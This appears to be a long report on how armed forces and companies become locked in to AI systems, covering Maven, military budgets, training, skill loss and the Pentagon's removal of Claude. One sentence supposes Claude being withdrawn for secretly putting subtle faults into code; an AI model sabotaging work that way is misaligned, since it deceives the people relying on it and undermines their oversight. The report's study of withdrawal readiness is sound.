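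The Navy created its robotics warfare rating, an enlisted job specialty, in February 2024. It described the first pool of sailors as "small and selective" (Correll, 2024, *Navy introduces new robotics warfare rating*). Sailors in enlisted grades four through nine, the highest, could apply to convert, and the Navy planned a separate advancement exam for them (C4ISRNet, *Meet the Navy’s first robotics warfare specialist*). The exam creates the kind of promotion path Rosen describes, because sailors advance by knowing robotics. But the rating is for enlisted sailors, who do not run the Navy, and it has no equivalent of Moffett's route to command.

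The Air Force had no career field for AI engineers when Sweeney proposed one in June 2025. It was also short of pilots. An Air Force memo from August 2024 put the shortage at 1,848, including 1,142 fighter pilots. Sweeney also proposed putting one general in charge of AI adoption for six to ten years. A long tenure would help that general overcome resistance, but someone who has spent ten years spreading AI through the Air Force is badly placed to decide whether to remove it.

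The most ambitious plan is for an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, along with new career paths in each military department (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An Army memo the next day ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*). Hegseth later said that each service would also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

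So far the joint command consists mainly of a planning team and a timetable. In a memo of November 30, the team's leaders planned to direct the services on robotics career fields on December 4 and set a deadline of January 7, 2027, for nominating a commander. They want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that a new command of this type needs authorization from Congress. According to the memo, the secretary could delegate the powers already available if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

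If the command opens, it will create senior posts that officers can reach by specializing in autonomous systems, which drone pilots lacked. On Rosen's account, these posts would matter more than the equipment the command buys. His account also gives a reason for doubt, because the initiative came from a civilian and the command will last only if the services keep promoting the officers who serve in it.

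### Are there enough specialists to lock anything in?

Career interests often protect the older technology. For years, Air Force promotion boards favored pilots of crewed aircraft, and in September 2019 the service still had only 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 authorized posts. The defense analyst Paul Scharre told The Washington Times (2020) that the Air Force had had "ample time" to produce enough crews, and that the open question was why it had not. It may have given them low priority, although constant combat operations also wore crews out.

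Jobs reserved for an older skill can remain after the units that needed it are gone. Over ten years the Air Force cut squadrons without reviewing the staff jobs it reserved for aviators. In August 2018 it found that 513 of 2,783 such jobs lacked an adequate justification, according to GAO. Given this inertia, ten robotics technicians and an unknown number of AI officers seem unlikely to control the Army's decisions. Some of the Pentagon's AI staff will also leave too soon to gain that kind of influence. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*, describes a "War Force" of young recruits who serve for two years.

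This objection is largely right about 2026. AI specialists are too few and too junior to block a withdrawal, and the officers who complain about new systems are often the ones who could do the work without them. Their resistance delays adoption, but it also preserves the organization's ability to work without the system.

The outlook for the next decade is less reassuring. The same inertia that now protects fighter pilots' posts will protect AI posts once they exist, and the plans for new commands would create many senior ones. Ordinary officers also matter more than AI specialists. A commander who earned a promotion by using software to cut an analysis section from forty people to ten has a stake in that software, even if they are not in an AI career field.

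The specialists' interests also depend on whether the organization replaces the system or withdraws it entirely. An AI officer's career depends on AI in general, not on one supplier's model, so AI officers may well welcome a replacement, and they have the skills to carry it out. Full withdrawal would remove the work they trained for, so their advice on it deserves more scrutiny.

### What an assessor should check

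Promotion records give the earliest warning. An assessor should ask how many people were eligible and how many were promoted at each rank, both among those who work with the system and among those who hold the older skill. The figures need to cover several years because, as with the drone pilots, one or two people can change a rate. It also helps to see who gets the staff and command posts that lead to higher rank. If holders of the older skill have stopped getting them, the service is losing its future senior people even while its total numbers stay steady.

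A count of the staff who can still do the older job should include their ranks and years of service. Ten analysts at different career stages are a much better fallback than ten who can all retire within three years. The number who joined the specialty last year also matters, because later recruiting cannot fill the gap left by a year with no intake.

An assessor will find it hardest to establish whether anyone gains by reporting faults. Sweeney suggests that AI engineers probe how operators use the software, much as intelligence staff in fighter squadrons play the enemy during planning. These engineers would be well placed to find problems, but they are unlikely to pursue them if the commander who writes their appraisals won credit for adopting the system. The assessor can ask who reported the last few serious faults, who appraised those people, and what jobs they hold now.

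## Budgets and contracts that commit the institution

A budget decision can tie an armed service to a system in a year or two, while promotion paths take decades to do so. Once a system has its own budget line, companies, officials and members of Congress plan around the money, and anyone who wants to end the system has to overcome their objections.

### From pilot to program of record

In the United States, a new defense technology often starts as a pilot. An office with research money pays a company for a prototype, and a few units try it for a year or two. If nobody finds more money, the pilot ends.

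A program of record has its own place in the Future Years Defense Program, the Pentagon's five-year budget plan. A service or defense agency includes the technology in its part of the plan, and the defense secretary's staff approves it. The president then asks Congress for the first year's money. The armed services committees authorize the program, and the appropriations committees provide the funds, usually a year at a time. Funding for later years is only planned, so the Pentagon or Congress can still drop the program. But a program of record continues by default, so someone has to propose ending it.

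The program also gets an office, with a manager and staff who work on nothing else. Its contractors can hire people because they expect several years of orders, and members of Congress learn how many of those jobs are in their districts. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who works at Georgetown University, says the status mainly signals to the services that they should handle training and maintenance. The services then start reviewing their doctrine, organization, personnel and facilities. In Horowitz's terms, a technology that had mostly required money begins to require organizational change, which is harder to reverse.

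Budget delays in Congress could also slow a withdrawal. When Congress fails to pass a budget by October 1, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds existing programs at about the previous year's level and holds up new ones. In October 2022, such a resolution delayed the transfer of parts of Project Maven, an AI program, to a new office, according to *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). An agency that needed a new program to retrain analysts might have to wait for a full budget, while the system it wanted to leave stayed funded.

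### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built, is the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. It combines drone video, satellite images, troop locations and other data on a shared map, marks objects that image-recognition models detect, and suggests which aircraft or weapons could strike them. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts keep up with surveillance footage.

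In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million to move the Maven Smart System from prototype to production. The first order was for $153 million, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract was meant to give access to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

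On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, September 30. His memo contained almost two dozen instructions, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. He transferred oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, to a program office in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, and moved Maven's contracts to an existing Army purchasing agreement. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

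It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Feinberg had allowed the research and engineering directorate to adjust the timetable if a step would disrupt service to users. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said only that Feinberg had ordered the transition. On November 24, Pentagon spokespeople would not say who ran the program, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. By then the Pentagon had renamed the AI office the Super Intelligence Office and removed most of its leaders from the website. An anonymous source told Vincent that Colonel Molly Solsbury, appointed director that summer, no longer held the post.

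Maven spread regardless of its budget status. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran began. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on October 1 the Marine Corps extended licenses to authorized staff at every level of the commands it covers. Probasco thinks Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly as a program of record. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a system is easy to remove just because it is still officially a pilot.

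### Could permanent status make faults easier to find?

Feinberg wrote that the new status would provide stable funding, rigorous testing standards and clear accountability for Maven's performance. These are good reasons, and they are directly relevant to safety.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026), an article in a Texas National Security Review roundtable, describes a test of an experimental target-recognition algorithm that Lin links to Project Maven. Developers had trained the algorithm on data from one sensor that detected a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it worked about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. Users who relied on the reported confidence would have had no warning. A well-funded testing program is more likely to catch such a fault than a pilot project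 funded one contract at a time.

Responsibility for Maven had also been divided. From 2022, the AI office paid for licenses and managed the text-processing functions, while NGA produced the image-recognition models. With a single program office, an analyst who finds a fault knows more clearly whom to tell.

But the people who find faults in Maven may now be closer to the people who promote it. The program director's job is to help the services expand and integrate Maven, according to *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, an official Department of Defense biography. Feinberg also moved the authority to approve Maven for use on military networks from NGA to the research and engineering directorate, so the official who could revoke that approval would work in the same directorate as the program director. The arrangement may still work well, particularly if outside testers can publish what they find and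 the Pentagon names the person in charge.

### The four costs of leaving

Officials who say a system is too expensive to abandon may mean any of four things: money already spent, fees for ending contracts, the price of a substitute, or political harm to people who benefit from the program.

In a hypothetical example, an agency discovers a fault in an AI platform after spending $300 million on it. It compares the costs of keeping the platform for three more years with those of returning to an older tool and more analysts.

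| Cost over three years, in $ million | Keep the platform | Leave, with the older tool still running | Leave, after scrapping the older tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 120 | 135 | 135 |
| Harm from the fault | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Termination fees | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Restoring the older method | 0 | 20 | 150 |
| Total | 270 | 165 | 295 |

The table leaves out the $300 million because the agency can't recover it whichever option it chooses. Anything useful it bought, such as clean data, already lowers the future costs. In practice, large past spending doesn't always prevent cancellation. The US Navy canceled its electromagnetic rail gun in 2021 after spending about $500 million, and the US Army canceled Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors, after spending at least $19 billion, according to Lin. Neither had become part of everyday work, so nobody needed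 a substitute.

Termination fees are often smaller than a reader might expect from a contract's headline value. Under US federal contracting rules, the government can end most contracts when that is in its interest. It pays for completed work and the reasonable costs of winding up, but not for the profit the contractor expected on the remaining work. Palantir's 2024 contract was of a type that commits the government only to a guaranteed minimum and whatever it orders, so raising the ceiling to $1.3 billion allowed the Pentagon to buy more without obliging it to. Fees can be higher under a multiyear contract with a cancellation charge.

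In the table, the cost of a substitute determines whether the agency saves money by leaving the platform. While the older tool still runs, leaving saves $105 million. Once the agency scraps that tool, leaving costs $25 million more than staying, so the agency is locked in even though the platform is just as faulty as before.

Replacing Maven with staff would be expensive. CSIS quotes an assessment that, in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Maven doesn't explain the whole difference, because an exercise is easier than a war and other technology improved over those twenty years. But even if a command needed only 200 people to do the work without Maven, it would have to find about 180 more.

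The cost of withdrawal also depends on what replaces the system. A Marine Corps message describes Maven as a commercial platform that contains data and interfaces owned by the Defense Department. That ownership should help another supplier take over, but it does much less to help people do the work by hand. Even replacing one component can be difficult, as the Pentagon found when it had to remove the language model Claude from Maven. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the main platform for commanding US forces, "that would lock them in for a decade."

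The agency's accounts don't include the political losses from withdrawing. Suppose the older tool still runs, so leaving would save $105 million. The program manager would still lose a program, the contractor would lose sales, and a member of Congress might lose 300 jobs in their district. If any of them can block the decision, the agency stays with the platform even though leaving would be better overall. Liebowitz and Margolis would call this a remediable error. It is also lock-in, but rebuilding the fallback wouldn't fix it, because the people who would lose from a withdrawal would still have to agree or be overruled.

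### Congress and the A-10

The US Air Force has spent more than a decade trying to retire the A-10, an armored attack aircraft that supports troops on the ground. In February 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel proposed retiring the whole fleet, about 280 aircraft, to save $3.5 billion over five years.

In May 2014 the House Armed Services Committee voted 41 to 20 for an amendment to block the Air Force's plan to retire the A-10. Its sponsor, Ron Barber, represented the Arizona district that includes Davis-Monthan Air Force Base, where many A-10s were stationed. In June the full House voted 300 to 114 to bar spending on retiring the aircraft. Candice Miller, who proposed that measure, represented a Michigan district with another A-10 base. The final defense act for fiscal 2015 prohibited retirement but let the Air Force move up to 36 aircraft to backup status. The next year's act required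 the Air Force to keep at least 171 in its main inventory.

In early 2016 the Pentagon postponed the A-10's final retirement to 2022. Congress blocked a smaller cut in 2021 and did not allow the Air Force to retire 21 aircraft until the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023. When the Air Force asked to retire all 162 remaining aircraft in fiscal 2026, Congress required it to keep at least 103 through September 2026.

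Local jobs explain only part of this. Most of the 300 members who voted to keep the A-10 had no A-10 base in their districts. Many soldiers trusted the aircraft, and opponents of retiring it doubted that the F-35, a newer fighter, could do the same work. GAO concluded in 2016 that the Air Force lacked good information on the gaps that retirement would leave. Congress was therefore also responding to what it would take to replace the A-10, which the Air Force had not worked out well enough to persuade members.

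The Air Force wanted to retire the A-10 to save money and buy newer aircraft. Congress might have agreed more quickly if the Air Force had asked to ground it because of a dangerous fault. Software also has fewer obvious local defenders than an aircraft with bases and maintenance crews. That could change as AI programs acquire buildings that employ people in congressional districts. Mazol said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a program of government-owned data centers for classified work.

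### Why forecasts are too optimistic

A program's managers usually know its faults best, but they also need to keep it funded. Lin argues that a manager's first concern is the program's survival, because a program that ends early can never prove its worth. Programs compete for the same money, so a manager who reports every problem candidly puts their own program at a disadvantage. The services compete for budgets and missions in much the same way, and a politician may praise a technology because it brings jobs to their district.

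Researchers call deliberate distortion of this kind strategic misrepresentation. Managers may also be sincere, having found a plausible excuse for each bad result. Outsiders can't tell whether a manager is sincere, and Lin notes that the effect on the institution may be the same either way. Military culture adds to the problem. Lin cites a RAND study of Future Combat Systems that found a belief among the program's managers that they had to stay positive to keep people motivated.

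Lin selected weapons that officials had called revolutionary, such as rail guns and airborne lasers, so these cases don't show how often such forecasts fail. Lin also accepts that no new technology would succeed without some optimism. In 1977, government auditors criticized the satellite navigation system now called GPS because its future users hadn't formally established a need for it. Today almost every US military vehicle, ship and aircraft relies on it, and the armed forces worry about depending on it too much.

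Lin recommends independent technical reviews and funding in stages, with each stage dependent on verified progress. The staging is meant to limit how much the government spends on an unproven technology. It could make withdrawal even easier if the institution also waited to cut the older method's funding until the new system had passed its tests. Optimistic forecasts encourage institutions to cut that funding earlier, because planners count the savings before anyone knows whether the new system works.

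### Warning signs in the budget

An early sign of lock-in is that funding for a system moves from research to procurement and maintenance, which shows that the institution is planning to rely on it. Costs may also spread to offices outside the original program. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reports that Maven now supports work on logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Each new use gives another office a reason to defend the system.

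The $2.3 billion request for fiscal 2027 covers both Maven and the Joint Fires Network, so an assessor can't tell from the total alone what either would cost to keep. The assessor should ask for separate figures, including the amount set aside for independent testing.

An institution can commit itself to an AI system by budgeting for savings in later years. If a five-year plan cuts thirty analyst posts because software will do their work, the institution is committed to the software before the analysts leave, because withdrawing it would mean finding money for thirty posts that are no longer in the plan.

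The most serious sign of lock-in is the removal of the budget line that paid for the older method. Suppose an agency drops its older image-reading tools from the fiscal 2028 budget, then finds a dangerous fault in the AI system in November 2027. If officials add the tools to the fiscal 2029 request in time, the money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, eleven months after they found the fault. If they miss that request, they wait another year. They may be able to move money from other accounts sooner, but large transfers need the approval of congressional committees.

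Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. An assessor should get a list of these systems and find out which still run, who pays for each, and when that funding ends.

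## Doctrine, training and the loss of older skills

An older system that still runs is a useful fallback only if people remember how to use it. Armed services shape what their people know through doctrine and training, which tend to follow the equipment units already have.

### How a tool becomes the standard method

At first, some staff officers choose to use a new tool while the manual still describes the older method. The next manual describes the work as people now do it, with the tool. Schools teach from that manual, so new officers learn the older method briefly or not at all. Exercise planners write scenarios with more targets and less time because a staff with the tool can cope with them. Eventually the service cuts headquarters posts because the work takes fewer people.

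This can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the older method. A commander who later shuts the tool down has too few people for the workload and a manual that does not cover how to work without it.

The US Army took some of these steps with Maven in early 2026, as *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes. In late February, instructors at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, spent a week learning to teach Maven. They were to develop a standard eight-hour course for the soldiers who operate it. The Command and General Staff College planned to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-career officers, and two more advanced schools were also to teach it. The Army planned to merge these efforts into a single training plan once it formally adopted the system. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said units were getting Maven so fast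 that training had to catch up.

An eight-hour course leaves plenty of time for other methods. The staff college matters more because its graduates go on to run headquarters staffs. College leaders want them to have "system parity", meaning that they can already use the systems in their units when they arrive. The aim is sensible, but it gives the college little reason to teach a method that units have dropped.

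Stenson doesn't mention any cuts to staffs or any lessons in working without Maven. The college could add such lessons fairly easily. For example, students could plan the same operation twice, once with Maven and once with the Command Post Computing Environment, an older system whose tasks Maven automates.

### When a new capability weakens a service

Kuo argues that services downgrade older capabilities as they build new ones. According to Kuo's doctoral dissertation, *Military Magic*, this is most dangerous when a service's commitments grow while its resources shrink. Its senior officers cannot meet those commitments with existing methods, so they gamble on a radically new capability that promises to do more with less. Because money is tight, they pay for it by stripping the older capabilities.

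The harm appears in war, where the new capability cannot carry out the service's missions alone and the enemy can exploit the absence of older capabilities. Combat units then have to recover the older methods while fighting.

Kuo tests this theory with three historical comparisons. One examines how the US Navy and Air Force prepared for strategic bombing after 1945 and then performed in Korea. Another includes the US Army's pentomic division, described in a later section. The third compares British and German tank forces.

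### British tanks in the desert

Britain had 20 tank battalions by the end of the First World War. In the early 1930s it still led the world in experiments with fast-moving tank formations, and it created a permanent tank brigade. But the army had shrunk greatly since 1918, and it had a larger empire to garrison. It seemed that a small army with tanks could win a major war without the masses of infantry and artillery that the last one had required.

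British tank formations came to contain little besides tanks. An armored division in 1940 had six tank regiments and only two or three infantry battalions. According to HistoryNet, the interwar tanks were fast but had thin armor and light guns, so the battalions that used them could not deal with serious resistance.

These weaknesses did little harm in the winter of 1940–41, when British forces in North Africa routed a much larger Italian army. German troops arrived in February 1941 and used their tanks together with anti-tank guns, often drawing British tanks toward guns their crews could not see. Most British tanks fired only solid shot, which was of little use against a gun crew behind cover. Infantry or artillery could have attacked the guns, but they were often elsewhere. In June 1941 the British lost about 90 tanks in a three-day offensive. They lost many more driving the Germans back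 that winter, then suffered a severe defeat at Gazala in early summer 1942.

The British army had to relearn combined arms, in which tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers support one another. It had used this approach successfully in 1918. During 1942 it replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armored division with an infantry brigade. At El Alamein that October, about twenty months after the Germans arrived in North Africa, infantry and engineers opened lanes through the minefields under a huge artillery bombardment, and the tanks followed.

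Germany started from a worse position, since the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks. When it rearmed in the 1930s, its army was growing quickly and could add tank divisions without giving up infantry or artillery. It also put motorized infantry, guns and engineers inside those divisions. This fits Kuo's theory, because the German army had the resources to add the new capability while keeping the old ones.

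However, two armies make a small sample, and they differed in many ways. Germany was preparing for a land war in Europe, while Britain also had to pay for a large navy and distant colonies. Searle gives a different account of what went wrong in *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, arguing that British ideas about tanks were coherent and innovative until 1935. The army then suppressed a new tank training manual and chose to mechanize its cavalry instead of expanding the Royal Tank Corps. It also stopped coordinating its branches' manuals and issued many separate training pamphlets instead.

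If Searle is right, the British failed more because they lost a common doctrine than because they gambled on tanks. His account suggests that one manual covering a task both with and without the AI software would do more to preserve the older method than a separate pamphlet for every tool.

### Does the theory apply to AI that saves staff?

In the George Mason University dissertation *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025), Kuo says the subject matters now because armed forces are trying to adapt to emerging technologies. But the dissertation's cases end in 1965, so applying its theory to AI is an extrapolation.

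An agency with a growing workload and a fixed budget has good reason to adopt software that lets fewer people do more. It may then take on commitments it could not meet without the software. Suppose an intelligence unit that once had forty analysts watching one region has shrunk to ten, and it now uses the software to watch three regions instead of one. Watching three regions by hand would take 120 analysts, so the share of the work that the analysts could do without the software (f) drops from about 25% to about 8%, although nobody else has left. The unit's managers would probably report the wider coverage as a gain in productivity.

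The risk, however, is usually smaller. The British army could not find out how its tank divisions would do against the Germans until it fought them, but an agency can have software and analysts read the same images for a year and compare the results before it cuts any jobs. Maven also had tens of thousands of users, so some faults should show up in ordinary work.

An agency that has dismissed its analysts could find recovery harder than the British did. Britain still had infantrymen and gunners in 1941, and wartime conscription supplied more, but it had to reorganize them and train them to work with tanks. The agency would first have to find new analysts, probably without a wartime budget. It may also take longer to accept that anything is wrong, because the British could see their tanks being destroyed, while a vehicle missed by an image-recognition model simply doesn't appear in the report.

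The theory therefore applies best to institutions that cut the older method before testing the new one. An institution that adopts AI so that it needs fewer staff has the same motive as the British army, but it does not take the same risk if it keeps its analysts through a long trial.

### Data and judgment

Even a long trial can mislead if conditions later change. This is a particular problem in war, as Goldfarb and Lindsay explain in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, meaning the filling in of missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a truck. Good data and clear judgment about what to do then become more valuable, because prediction has to be combined with them. A summary of the argument from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action.

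An online shop has millions of similar past sales to learn from and a clear aim, so it can make good use of AI predictions. In war the data may be scarce, the enemy may be trying to corrupt it, and commanders may disagree about their aims. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war.

Their argument implies that AI works well where an institution has already arranged its data and judgment to suit it. A headquarters might replace patrols' written notes with standard forms that software can read, and turn a commander's priorities into fixed rules for alerts. If it later shuts the software down, analysts are left with forms that omit details they would have wanted and rules that made sense only alongside the model's scores. A plan for full withdrawal has to cover the forms and rules as well as the software.

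Some of the same work makes withdrawal easier. Accurate, well-labeled images help a substitute model, and a school can use them to train new analysts. Clear written priorities help anyone who takes over the task. To benefit from this, an institution should keep the raw reports along with the versions it prepared for the software.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labor, in which machines predict and people judge, should keep people in practice at the judgments they still make, but someone who only ever judges a model's output may never learn how an image can deceive. Newer systems also carry out whole tasks, including many of the smaller judgments along the way, so their users get less practice than this division suggests.

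### How fast do unaided skills fade?

Some of the best direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor works. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centers that Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. The centers introduced AI in late 2021 and used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

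The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were highly experienced and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The second group had fewer women and more patients under sedation. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, but others may remain. Zhou also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect detection. If the doctors were busier in the second period, they might have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill.

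A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

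| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The less experienced doctors seem to have improved, but most of that improvement disappears once the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the examinations.

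The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning during the two-year trial could have hidden some decline.

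Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced the software. That study has the same weakness, since doctors may have been improving for other reasons. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is. Sánchez appraises nine main studies, including the Polish one but not the Norwegian trial.

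The Norwegian trial is the closer match to a withdrawal because it took the software away. Its result is encouraging for institutions that act early, since experienced people who have used AI for some months can probably return to unaided work without much difficulty. None of these studies followed people who had used AI for ten years or had never learned to work without it, so they offer little reassurance to an institution that has used AI long enough to replace most of its staff.

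### Bringing back celestial navigation

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, using an instrument called a sextant. The US Navy's college training program stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. A generation of officers went without the skill before the Navy decided to restore it.

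The Navy restored celestial navigation training in stages. It brought the subject back for the navigators of surface warships in 2011, according to Ocean Navigator. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the head of the Navy ordered its return for new officers in 2015, and lists several reasons why satellite navigation might fail, including electrical faults, satellite malfunctions and cyberattacks. The Navy also added the subject to the manual that sets what every new officer must know, so that it would remain a requirement after the people who restored it had moved on.

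The Academy added only three hours of celestial navigation to an existing navigation course, with slides, homework and tests. KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* points out that three hours would not make students skilled with a sextant, and Lieutenant Christine Hirsch, who taught navigation there, described the change as "baby-stepping". Outside the course, nearly 600 students a year saw celestial navigation used on summer cruises, and the Academy's offshore sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda once its boats were 50 miles from shore.

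People may not practice a skill even after it is put back in the manual. According to a 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, the Coast Guard required its largest ships to stay proficient in celestial navigation, yet most of their sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from the officers on watch. An assessor who checked only for the written requirement and the equipment could easily have concluded that the fallback worked.

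The Navy also had advantages that an institution using AI may lack. It restored the skill before any emergency, and many serving officers had learned it earlier in their careers. The method hardly changes, so an old textbook is still useful. An analyst who returns to reading satellite images after ten years, however, has to learn to recognize the vehicles and camouflage introduced since. Skills that depend on current knowledge need regular practice on current material, and reviving a course when the need arises is a poor substitute.

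### Engineers who no longer write code

Companies that develop AI have handed more of their own work to it than most institutions have. Anthropic reported in its share prospectus that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) notes that the company did not specify what counts as a contribution.

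The figure shows that Anthropic's engineers use Claude for almost all their code, but it doesn't show that they couldn't write code without it. Many of them learned to program before such tools existed, and they still direct much of the work. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that the company said in September that staff did about 90% of its research and development in "collaboration" with Claude, with people closely directing it. Claude led 26% of the work, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

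Some of the code is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude (Anthropic, 2025). That work included convenient internal tools and extra documentation, and the company could give up much of it without serious harm.

Some reasons for concern remain. Boris Cherny, who heads the company's coding product, said in January 2026 that he had written no code by hand for more than two months, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder later quoted another employee who had gone about five months without writing any. Some respondents to the 2025 survey worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. Others said junior colleagues asked them questions less often, which could slow the training of new experts.

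The volume of work may be a bigger obstacle than lost skill. Anthropic's prospectus put each engineer's daily code at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If engineers returned to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 2% of the current volume, and even in 2024 they had some help from Claude. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, so the real loss would be smaller, but the company could hardly keep all its current projects going. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also given an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, so part of the jump may reflect a change in what the company counts.

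Engineers would also have to maintain code they did not write. In the 2025 survey, some said they spent extra effort understanding Claude's code because they had not written it themselves. An excellent programmer may need weeks to learn an unfamiliar system, and by late 2026 much of Anthropic's code would be unfamiliar to everyone who worked there. This matters most if Claude is withdrawn because it has been putting subtle faults into the code, since people would then have to check the existing code as well as write new code.

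Anthropic would avoid most of these problems if only its newest model had a fault, because it could go back to an earlier one.

Anthropic could measure how well its engineers would cope if AI were withdrawn by having a sample of them repair real faults in its current code for a week without it. It would need to time them and check their repairs, because people are poor judges of how these tools affect their work. The 2025 survey cites research by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped up their work. The company should report the results for recent hires separately, since some of them may never have done the job without AI.

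## The removal of Claude from US military systems

In 2026 the Pentagon took roughly seven months to stop using Claude. It changed suppliers because it wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and Anthropic insisted on two limits. Nobody had found that the model malfunctioned. Court filings, leaked memos and officials' remarks document in unusual detail how long the removal took and what delayed it.

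### Why the Pentagon dropped Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how that use grew. The government cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

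In early 2026 Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified networks. One reason, according to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, was that Claude was the easiest frontier model to run on Amazon's cloud service, which supplied the largest part of the Pentagon's shared cloud.

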